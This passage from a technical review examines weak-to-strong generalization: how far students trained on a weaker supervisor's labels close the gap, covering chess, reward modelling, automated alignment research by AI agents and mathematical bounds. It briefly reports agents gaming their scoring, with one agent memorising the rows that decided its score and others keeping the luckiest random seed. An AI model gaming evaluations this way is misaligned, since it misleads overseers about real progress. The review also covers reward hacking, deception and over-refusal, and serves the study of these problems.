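| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B | 8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 0.89 | 3.3 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B | 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 | 1.8 |

The Qwen results are surprising because the supervisor solves only 7% of the puzzles, yet the largest student learns from its labels to solve 38%, almost as many as when it is trained on correct labels. In the study's evaluation, none of these models solved any puzzles before finetuning. The weak labels may have mostly taught the students how to answer, while the students used their own knowledge of chess to solve the puzzles. OpenAI's larger models could already answer, so weak labels had less to teach them and could do more harm. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the much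 lower fractions in the OLMo family.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Since PGR on chess was high for small steps in model size and low for large ones, Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large step with several small ones. The method, called bootstrapping, works as follows:

1. The smallest model labels a set of puzzles, and a slightly larger model trains on those labels.
2. This second model labels a new set of 50,000 puzzles, and a third, larger model trains on them.
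3. The third model does the same for the largest one.

Bootstrapping used three rounds of weak-to-strong training, with two intermediate model sizes. It raised PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept improving with size instead of flattening.

A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Write S for the shortfall of the current student, D for the number of points by which the next model's ceiling is higher, and f for the fraction recovered in each step. The next student starts from a gap of S + D, so

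next shortfall = (1 − f) × (S + D)

Suppose the supervisor scores 20%, the three larger models have ceilings of 35%, 50% and 65%, and each model supervises the next, recovering 40% of the gap at each step. The students then score 26%, 35.6% and 47.4%, and the last one falls 17.6 points short of its ceiling. If the smallest model supervises the largest directly and only 10% of the gap is recovered, the student scores 24.5% and falls 40.5 points short. If the chain continues with the same fraction recovered (f) and the same rise in ceiling (D) at each step, the shortfall levels off at (1 − f) × D / f, or 22.5 points here, however large the final model gets. This depends on f staying at 40%, which the chess experiment is too short to establish.

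In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising because PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap in model size widened, so supervising in several small steps had no advantage in PGR over one large step.

That can't be the full explanation. By the formula above, a chain should help even if f is the same for steps of every size, because each step also recovers part of what the earlier ones missed. With f = 0.1 and the ceilings from the example, three steps would recover about 19% of the total gap, compared with 10% for a direct step. The formula assumes that a weakly trained intermediate model is as useful a supervisor as any other model with the same score. That may be wrong, because if the intermediate model has learned to make its own supervisor's mistakes consistently, they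 may be easier for the next student to copy.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried a chain of models from Qwen3-0.6B up to Qwen3-14B. Compared with direct training, the chain raised accuracy by 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter student, 0.5 for the 8-billion and 1.0 for the 14-billion. The gain was largest where direct training had recovered the smallest fraction of the gap, which fits OpenAI's explanation, though the differences are small.

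### Reward modelling

A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use its scores to decide which of an assistant's answers to reinforce. Of the three main tasks in the OpenAI study, reward modelling is closest to how companies train the assistants they deploy.

Burns and colleagues used comparisons from the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. The model scores a conversation with each of the two candidate answers, and the difference between the scores determines the probability it assigns to each preference. As on the language tasks, the supervisors' labels were probabilities. The "correct" labels are the choices of OpenAI's human raters, so the ceiling measures how well a model predicts their choices.

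Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. They almost never recovered more than 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in training compute.

The paper describes the trend in two ways that seem to conflict but can both be right. In a figure caption, it calls both the generalization and the scaling on this task "poor", which fits the students' accuracy. In the passage on bootstrapping, which covers language tasks and reward modelling together, it describes PGR as rising or staying roughly constant as the gap between supervisor and student widens. If PGR is 10% for every student, the fraction is constant, but students gain only a tenth of the extra accuracy that larger models make possible, and the shortfall, 90% of the gap, grows as the gap widens.

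Even a doubling of PGR from 10% to 20% would shrink the shortfall only if the gap widened by less than 12.5%.

### Overfitting to the supervisor

Some of the poor result comes from training for too long. As training continues, the student gets better at predicting its supervisor's labels on new examples, including the mistaken labels, and its answers become less accurate. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. The student's overfitting can happen before it has seen any example twice.

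Reward-model accuracy usually rose throughout training when the gap in training compute was small, but when the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to drop well before the end of a single pass through the data.

EleutherAI suggests that a pretrained student starts with a strong leaning towards the intended task because it already represents that task well. On this account, the rule "answer as the supervisor would" fits the weak labels better than the intended task does. The student's initial leaning still dominates after a few examples, but the student moves towards the supervisor's rule as it sees more. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simple networks, likewise derives both the student's improvement over its teacher and the loss of that improvement under prolonged training.

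This can be true alongside the finding that larger students agree with their supervisors less, which also holds for reward modelling. A large student may end training with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a small student has, but more than it had itself halfway through.

To see how much accuracy the students lost, Burns and colleagues used the point in training where each student scored best against the human labels. This raised PGR on reward modelling by about 5 percentage points. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck.

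The researchers call this "cheating" because finding the peak requires correct labels, as it does on the language tasks. A developer can still stop when the student best matches the weak labels on held-out examples, but a student that is learning the supervisor's mistakes keeps improving on that measure. On the language tasks, stopping this way gained only about 5 of the 15 points of PGR that stopping at the true peak would have added.

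### Generative finetuning

A second method, generative finetuning, made a bigger difference on reward modelling and doesn't need correct labels. Before giving the student any weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and answers in the comparison data, without showing it which answers people had preferred. They hoped that training on relevant text would give the qualities that people judge a more prominent place in the model's internal representations. In earlier work by other researchers, a model trained on the text of online reviews came to represent whether a review was positive, although nobody had labelled the reviews.

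Generative finetuning also improves a reward model trained on correct labels, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra step. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points against this higher ceiling. The shortfall probably shrank too. For example, if PGR rose from 10% to 25%, the shortfall would shrink as long as the extra step widened the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling by less than 20%.

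Some of the answers in the data may come from people or stronger models, and text of that quality might not be available for a task that people can't do well themselves. However, the researchers also included the answers that raters liked least, so the text didn't directly reveal which answers raters preferred.

Combining generative finetuning with stopping at the true peak gave a PGR of about 30–40%. Stopping at the true peak isn't usable in practice, and without it a realistic figure is closer to 20–30%, which leaves about three quarters of the gap.

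### Later attempts to reduce overfitting

Burns and colleagues tried several standard remedies without much success, including stronger weight decay, dropout and averaging the model's weights over training. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were very bad (around 60% accurate), but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70–80%.

EleutherAI had the trained student relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. If the student is better than its supervisor, the new labels should contain fewer mistakes. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement on language tasks. Dropping the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier trained on the student's activations also gave no consistent improvement.

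*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a selective version of relabelling on mathematics problems. The supervisor answers every question ten times, and the student trains only on questions where enough of the answers agree. The student then answers the discarded questions repeatedly, and the researchers keep those it answers consistently. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the large model on both sets.

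When DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model supervised its 67-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the first stage raised PGR from 51% to 83% and the second raised it to 90%. The reported scores imply a gap of about 27 points, so the unrecovered part fell from about 13 points to under 3. In a separate test with Llama 3 models, keeping all of the student's answers in the second stage didn't help and usually made results worse, which may be why EleutherAI's unfiltered relabelling failed.

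Shi and colleagues also found that a stricter filtering threshold made the remaining labels more accurate but removed mainly hard questions, and beyond some point the student got worse. The best threshold varied a lot between tasks, and finding it requires correct answers, which is also a problem for early stopping. The experiments cover only mathematics and one student size in each model family, so they don't show whether the gains would last as students grow.

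In *Trust Functions*, the filter is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. On chess, the filter raised the PGR of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo student from 0.38 to 0.50 and cut its shortfall from 16.2 points to 13.0. The largest Qwen student reached 44.1%, above its ceiling of 39.9%. Most of that excess seems to come from the choice of puzzles, because the same model scored 43.6% when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on the selected puzzles with correct labels. The usual ceiling therefore understated how well the model could score with correct labels.

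This filter also needs correct labels for its own training, and for chess these came from the same kind of puzzles. It worked to some extent with 1,000 labelled puzzles, but much better with 50,000. A developer with that many correct labels could train the student on them directly.

For reward modelling, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on public datasets of human and AI preferences. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student on one of these datasets, HelpSteer3. The supervisor, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 74.0%, and the ceiling was 79.3%.

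| Method | Student's score | PGR | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 75.7% | 0.32 | 3.6 |
| Confidence loss | 71.9% | −0.40 | 7.4 |
| Updates of lower rank (fewer trainable parameters) | 75.5% | 0.28 | 3.8 |
| Early stopping on validation data | 76.5% | 0.47 | 2.8 |
| Penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values | 76.7% | 0.51 | 2.6 |
| Penalty for changing the internal activations | 77.6% | 0.67 | 1.7 |

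The last method, which Le and colleagues propose, compares the student's activations with those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises large differences. Its lead is encouraging but uncertain, because each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points on the 915 test comparisons, and the researchers chose the penalty's strength on this same dataset.

Plain finetuning did better here than in OpenAI's experiments. Across six datasets, the PGR of the Llama student ranged from 32% to 146%, though the gaps were only 2 to 5 points. One possible reason is that both Llama models had already been trained as assistants, which resembles OpenAI's generative finetuning. The student was also only about eight times as large as its supervisor. With Qwen models, the gap was below one point on four of the six datasets, so PGR there means very little.

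When Le and colleagues tested the reward models on preferences from a different dataset, the change of dataset caused more of the shortfall than the weak labels did. Plainly finetuned students fell 6.4 points short, on average, of a model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. Strong models trained on correct labels from the original dataset fell 5.2 points short of that same model, which leaves only 1.2 points for weak supervision.

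### Why the tasks might differ

Some of the experiments by Burns and colleagues bear on why plain finetuning worked so much better on language tasks than on reward modelling, but none of them settles the question.

The supervisor's mistakes may be easier to learn on some tasks than on others. The researchers tested whether this affects how much the student improves on its supervisor, but only on language data. In one experiment, supervisor and student were linear classifiers using the same model's activations, and the supervisor could see only some of the features. The student could therefore copy the supervisor's rule exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they matched the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. This fits the earlier result that students gain almost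 nothing when imitation is trivial. However, the researchers didn't measure whether mistakes are more predictable in chess or reward modelling than on the language tasks.

Another possibility is that the models know less about some tasks from pretraining, or represent them less clearly. The gain from generative finetuning supports this for reward modelling. The evidence is weaker for chess. The pretraining data included games between fairly strong players, but it recorded the moves they played, whereas solving a puzzle requires finding the best move.

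Weak chess supervisors might also be right mostly on easy puzzles, leaving students with few correctly labelled hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested part of this by training models only on easy puzzles with correct answers. These models did well on the full test set, even when the training puzzles were very easy. On the hardest puzzles they were no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. A lack of correctly labelled hard puzzles can therefore explain failures on hard puzzles, but probably not the low overall accuracy, which more likely comes from wrong labels.

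Another untested explanation is that the ceiling keeps rising on chess, which makes a constant fraction harder to maintain. On language tasks the ceiling saturates, which may have helped the fraction rise.

The training procedures also differed. The language students made two passes over their data with early stopping, while the chess students made five and the reward models made one, both without early stopping. The lack of early stopping can't explain much of the difference for reward modelling, where even perfect stopping added only about 5 points. On chess, five passes over the same weak labels gave students more opportunity to learn the mistakes in them, but the researchers didn't vary the number of passes separately from the task.

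## High fractions found on small models and tested on larger ones

Developers often look for a training method on small models, where experiments take less compute, and then apply it to large ones. A method that closes most of the performance gap on small models may close much less of the gap on large ones. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, AI agents searched for methods that closed as much of a gap as possible on small open models, and the researchers then tested some of those methods on larger models.

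In the April study, which used PGR, Wen and colleagues had nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 work on one pair of models. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The task was reward modelling on pairs of chatbot answers, where OpenAI's students had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The test combined new comparisons from the training datasets with comparisons from two other datasets.

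Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods by hand, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, trained models and exchanged results and code through a shared forum. Their best method reached 0.97, which reduced the unrecovered share of the gap from 77% to 3%. Because the models and the test stayed the same, the absolute shortfall also shrank by a factor of about 26.

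The result depended partly on how the researchers organised the search. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that without these suggestions the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human-tuned one.

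### From chat to mathematics and coding

Before changing the size of the models, the researchers moved two of the agents' methods from chat preferences to two new tasks. One was judging whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct, and the other was judging whether code is correct. The researchers allowed themselves to retune each method's settings but not to add or remove components.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
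|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method on chat (PGR 0.97) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | worse than no help |

On coding, the best method still did about twice as well as the best human-tuned one, but it closed only 47% of the gap, compared with 97% on chat. The second method relies heavily on the student's zero-shot answers, given before any training on the task, and Wen and colleagues point out that these are much weaker for code than for mathematics. So a fraction close to 1 on one task could fall by half on another, even with models of the same size.

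### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat answers are. Their best configuration improved the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The technical post by Wen and colleagues identifies the method used in the trial as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Anthropic describes it as the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method, but it wasn't the one that had reached 0.97. Another method in the same post reached 0.93.

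The 0.5 is also a gain in evaluation points, not a PGR of 0.5 or 0.005. Converting it to a PGR requires the supervisor's score and the ceiling for Sonnet 4, and the researchers report neither. A gain of 0.5 points would close an extra 50% of a 1-point gap, but only an extra 2.5% of a 20-point gap.

On the small models, EM posterior recovered 55 percentage points more of the gap than the best human-tuned method did. Assuming the baseline in the Sonnet 4 trial was about as good as that human-tuned method, an equally large improvement would equal 0.5 points only if the whole gap was about 0.9 points. A gap that small is possible but would be surprising, so EM posterior probably recovered less of the gap on Sonnet 4 than on the small models.

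### How the method works

EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard way of alternating between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimates. Here the hidden quantity is the correct label. The method treats the supervisor's label as unreliable evidence about it and combines that evidence with the strong model's own opinion:

1. The algorithm asks the strong model, before any finetuning, which of two answers is better. It uses several wordings and shows the answers in both orders. Each time it records the margin, which is how much more probable the model makes "A" than "B".
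2. For each comparison, it notes how confident the supervisor was, the average margin, how much the margins varied, and whether they point the same way as the supervisor's label.
3. From these features it estimates how often the supervisor chooses A when A really is better, and how often it chooses A when B is better. It never sees a correct label, so it picks the estimates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
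4. It combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's preference by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that A is better. It then adjusts these probabilities so that they are sharp where the evidence is clear and soft where it isn't.
5. It finetunes the student on these probabilities in place of the original labels.
6. It uses the student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again, recomputes the probabilities and trains again. There are two such rounds.

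Write p for the probability that the strong model's margins give to A. Let a be the chance that the supervisor would give its actual label if A were better, and b the chance that it would give that label if B were better. Step 4 then computes

P(A is better) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the supervisor chooses B on a type of comparison where it picks the better answer 60% of the time, so a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. If the strong model gives A a probability of 80%, the combined probability for A is 73%, and the student learns to prefer A despite the label. If the strong model gives A only 55%, the combined probability is 45%, and the student learns to prefer B.

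Wen and colleagues think the method went wrong on Sonnet 4 because the model's margins on the production comparisons were too small to correct many labels. When p is close to 50%, the formula mostly reproduces the supervisor's label, so the method becomes close to plain training on weak labels.

Weak margins should also damage step 3. If p were exactly 50% on every comparison, a supervisor that was right 90% of the time would choose A as often as one that guessed, and the algorithm couldn't tell them apart.

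The researchers suspect that they failed to bring out the model's full ability to judge which answers are helpful. They had asked it only for a single token, "A" or "B", and hadn't tried letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the text of each answer. This explanation is plausible, because a much more capable model would be expected to judge helpfulness better, but it hasn't been tested.

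If this explanation is right, the failed trial is weak evidence that the fraction falls as models grow. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, and the study has no models of intermediate size to separate the effects of these changes. The trial does show that a PGR of 0.78 can depend on a signal that someone has to find again in each new model.

Choosing methods on small models can also rule out good ones. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed in the agents' experiments because the models weren't capable enough. On a large model, some of them might do better than the methods that scored best on small models.

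### Headroom closed on ten alignment failures

The second study appeared in August and had no weak supervisor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score from public benchmarks. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

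For each benchmark, the score was

headroom closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The study takes the geometric mean of its results on three to five benchmarks for each failure, so the combined result is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

The table lists the combined fraction for each failure and the larger model on which the researchers later tried a method. The fractions are for the small models only.

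| Failure | Headroom closed | Small model | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
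| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |

The highest and lowest fractions both come from Qwen 2B, so the spread depends a lot on the failure and the benchmarks used to measure it. Results also vary between benchmarks for the same failure. In the appendices to the paper's first version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best sycophancy method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its combined figure was 26%, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third.

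The methods the agents were allowed to use mattered just as much. Agents restricted to ordinary supervised finetuning on the sycophancy task closed only 4.5–6% of the headroom, depending on the data they could use. If the headroom closed differs between two model sizes, the difference could therefore come from the agents' search rather than from the models.

The fraction closed can also depend on the test. The chosen method closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. The researchers also tested it with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the result from 1 (safest) to 10. On prompt injection, the method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which closes about 86% of the distance to a rating of 1. On deception, it lowered the rating from 7.5 to 5.7, which closes about 28%.

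### Searching against the reported score

Part of a high fraction may come from the search for the best score. Chen and colleagues note that their best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. On deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, so the 82% wasn't the result of one lucky search, but each run also kept its best score. In the April study, agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.

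A search can also find a real improvement that holds on only one test. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others from the usual set. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a cruder case, in which an agent memorised the rows that determined its score. Its apparent lead vanished once the researchers disclosed that they would also use a held-out test. Such gains can shrink on a larger model even if the method works equally well at every size.

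### The larger models

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method that did best on a benchmark held out from the agents and reran it on the larger model in the table. The chosen methods still improved results on the held-out benchmark. In the Petri audits, the larger models trained with these methods were at least as safe as their untrained versions.

This result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but it doesn't show whether the fraction of headroom closed stayed as high on the larger models. A method that closed 80% of the headroom on a small model and 40% on a larger one would still clearly improve the larger model. The researchers plot held-out scores before and after training at both sizes, but they don't report headroom fractions for the larger models. The percentages in the table can't be used as the small-model figures in a comparison because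 they come from different benchmarks, the ones the agents were trying to improve.

Four of the ten pairs also switch to a different family of models. This makes the result a stronger test of the methods' robustness, but makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. Among pairs from one family, the largest increase in size is from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B, for deception.

The study also reports fractions for much larger models, but these come from new searches on those models, not from methods carried over. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve spent a week on Qwen2.5-72B, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the 72-billion-parameter one. These drops close about 25% and 40% of the distance to a rating of 1, leaving the averages 3.9 and 3.3 points above it.

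The larger model did better on both measures. But Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two runs directly, since the models come from different families.

Both results also depended on a limit on needless refusals. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6% on the study's combined measure, which penalises methods that leave some behaviours unimproved. A rejected method scored 48.0%, but its model refused harmless requests more often. Ignoring such side effects can more than double the measured fraction, so comparisons between model sizes have to hold them fixed as well.

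### A ceiling that can't rise

If the supervisor stays fixed and the performance gap recovered (PGR) stays constant, larger models fall further short of their ceiling, because the ceiling rises with model size. When the ceiling is a perfect score, it can't rise, so the gap to be closed changes only if the untrained model's score changes. That gap shrinks if larger models behave better before training.

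Suppose a small model behaves well in 40% of test cases before training and a larger one in 70%. If a method closes 80% of the gap to 100% on both, the small model reaches 88% and the larger one 94%, leaving gaps of 12 and 6 points. If the method closes only 60% of the gap on the larger model, that model also reaches 88%, so both models are left with a 12-point gap even though the fraction closed is 20 percentage points lower on the larger one.

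The reverse happens if larger models start out worse. If a larger model behaves well in only 20% of cases before training and the method closes 80% of the gap to 100%, the model reaches 84%, which is still 16 points short.

Chen and colleagues chose models and benchmarks so that the untrained score was between 5% and 90%, so the headroom ranged from 10 to 95 points. A method that closes 80% of the headroom leaves 2 points when the headroom is 10 points and 19 when it is 95.

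Headroom closed is also measured against a perfect score, which nobody has to show is possible, whereas a PGR ceiling is a score that the model has reached. A small model may be unable to reach 100% on a benchmark with any training method, because it can't identify what a source document supports or because some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. The study's lower limit of 5% was meant to exclude tasks that a model can't do, but it can't remove the problem entirely. Headroom closed may therefore rise with model size only because larger models are more capable, even if the method works no better. PGR partly corrects for this, since greater capability would also raise its ceiling.

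Another experiment in the August study shows how much the choice of ceiling matters. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training, had closed 72%. If the released model is the ceiling instead, the agents closed roughly 90% of the gap. Anthropic fairly describes the scores as nearly matching those of its production models, but about a third of the gap to a perfect score remained.

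Here the agents ran on Sonnet 5, which is only slightly weaker than the model they were training, the early Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158. The experiment is evidence that such a search can work on a very capable model, but it hardly tests what happens when the agents are much weaker than the model they train.

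### How far 4.7 times is

The larger models in the ten reruns had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters as the small ones. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, a model with 4.7 times the parameters takes about 22 times the compute to train. The largest of OpenAI's models took about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

A slow decline would be easy to miss over such a short range. If the headroom closed on deception fell by 5 percentage points with every doubling in model size, it would drop from 82% on Gemma 2B to about 71% on Gemma 9B, which would still look like a successful transfer. Ten doublings up from Gemma 2B, it would be 32%.

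The benchmarks are also too small to detect such a decline in a single pair. They average about 200 test examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With 50 points of headroom, the standard error of the fraction is 7 percentage points, before counting the noise in the untrained model's score. Five of the ten pairs cover only one doubling.

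## Simplified mathematical models: when the fraction approaches one and what limits it

Experiments can cover only a few model sizes, and changing the size of a language model usually changes other things too. In a simple enough mathematical model, researchers can calculate the fraction and let one quantity grow without limit while holding the others fixed.

Most of these calculations use linear regression or random feature networks. In linear regression, a prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights. A random feature network is a two-layer neural network whose first layer has random weights that never change, so training adjusts only the second layer, which is also a weighted sum. The strength of such a network is defined as its number of units, and its error can be calculated from a formula.

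This simplicity requires the features to stay fixed. A language model gets its features from pretraining, but finetuning can change them. Dong and colleagues defend the simplification by citing evidence that finetuning a large model works approximately like linear regression on features the model already has. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) are less satisfied with it, because OpenAI's students did better when finetuning changed the whole network than when it trained only a final layer.

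These analyses mostly measure performance by average squared error. In the examples below, a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. If the ceiling's error is zero, the gap equals the supervisor's error and the shortfall equals the student's error.

### Disagreement and the guaranteed gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels:

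student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

Disagreement, or misfit, is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes unlimited weak labels and a student that fits them as well as it can. The set of functions that the student can represent must include the correct one and be convex, meaning that the set also contains the average of any two of its functions.

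The proof treats each function as a point and squared error as squared distance. The trained student is the point in its set closest to the supervisor, and the correct function is in the same set. Because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance between the supervisor and the correct function is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the inequality above.

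Write M for the disagreement and, as before, G for the gap. Since the student can represent the correct function, the ceiling's error is zero, and the theorem gives

PGR ≥ M / G and shortfall ≤ G − M

With a gap of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.05, the student recovers at least half of the gap. If a worse supervisor widens the gap to 0.2 and the disagreement stays at 0.05, the guaranteed fraction drops to 0.25 and the shortfall may be as large as 0.15. The disagreement would have to double to keep the guaranteed fraction at one half, and triple to keep the shortfall to at most 0.05.

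A larger student doesn't help here and may do worse. If it can represent everything the smaller student can, it fits the weak labels at least as closely, so its disagreement with the supervisor can't grow. Once it can represent the supervisor's function, it copies the supervisor exactly and PGR is zero. OpenAI's larger student language models disagreed with their supervisors more, so another factor must have affected those results, such as better pretrained features or limited training.

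The bound is attractive because measuring disagreement requires no correct labels, but a developer can't check whether the student can represent the correct function. If the student's best approximation has an error of ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order √ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.01 reduces the guarantee by about 0.1, which would eliminate it in the example.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to classification with cross-entropy. They note that the functions a real model can represent usually don't form a convex set, so they study weighted averages of several strong models. This adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows, but developers usually train only one strong model.

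### How the student's error depends on the supervisor's

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can outperform its supervisor simply by being larger. Both are random feature networks of the same kind. The supervisor has a limited number of units but unlimited correctly labelled data, so its size is its only source of error. The student has infinitely many units. Its trainable weights start at zero, and it is trained only on the supervisor's labels.

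Suppose the correct answer depends on a few strong patterns in the data. The supervisor has too few units to isolate them, so its predictions also contain many weaker, irrelevant patterns. The student learns strong patterns quickly and weak ones slowly. If training stops at the right time, the student has learned the useful part of the supervisor's predictions and hardly any of the rest. With unlimited training, it would learn the rest too and match the supervisor's error.

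For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the student's error shrinks at least as fast as the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.49. This exponent depends on an extra assumption, Gaussian universality, that replacing certain functions of the data with Gaussian random variables wouldn't change the expected error. For a linear network with suitable data, the exponent is 2 without this assumption. In simulations, the fitted exponents were 1.85 for ReLU networks and 2.03 for linear networks.

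If the exponent is p and the ceiling's error is zero, then ignoring constants and logarithms,

PGR = 1 − (supervisor's error)^(p − 1)

| Supervisor's error | Student's error (p = 1.49) | PGR (p = 1.49) | Student's error (p = 2) | PGR (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

PGR approaches 1 here because the supervisor improves, while the student is infinitely large in every row. The gap also narrows from 0.5 to 0.01, so the shortfall falls very quickly. Reading the table from bottom to top shows what happens as the supervisor falls further behind. PGR drops and the gap widens, and both changes increase the shortfall.

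Medvedev and colleagues note that PGR is too coarse for this problem. A PGR approaching 1 means that the student's error shrinks faster than the supervisor's, but does not measure how much faster. With a supervisor error of 0.01, the two exponents give similar PGRs, 0.90 and 0.99, but student errors that differ by a factor of ten.

The analysis also covers tasks that get more complex as the models grow, so that the supervisor's error stays about the same. In its linear example, the student's error is then at most 100 times the square of the supervisor's. This guarantees that the student does better than the supervisor at any model size if the supervisor's error is below 0.01. Above that level, the bound is larger than the supervisor's error, so it doesn't guarantee a gain.

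*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* raises the ReLU exponent from 1.49 to 2 for targets with a single level of complexity, again assuming universality. The exponent can be lower for targets that mix simple and complex parts. In one example it is 5/3, because by the time the student has learned the complex part, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's mistakes on the simple part.

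### A fixed supervisor and an ever larger student

Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on how good the student can get. If L is the supervisor's error, then

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾ × L²

An infinitely large student can't get around this. Under a supervisor with an error of 0.5, no student can have an error below 0.19. The highest possible PGR therefore depends on how good the ceiling is:

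| Ceiling's error | Gap | Highest possible PGR | Smallest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

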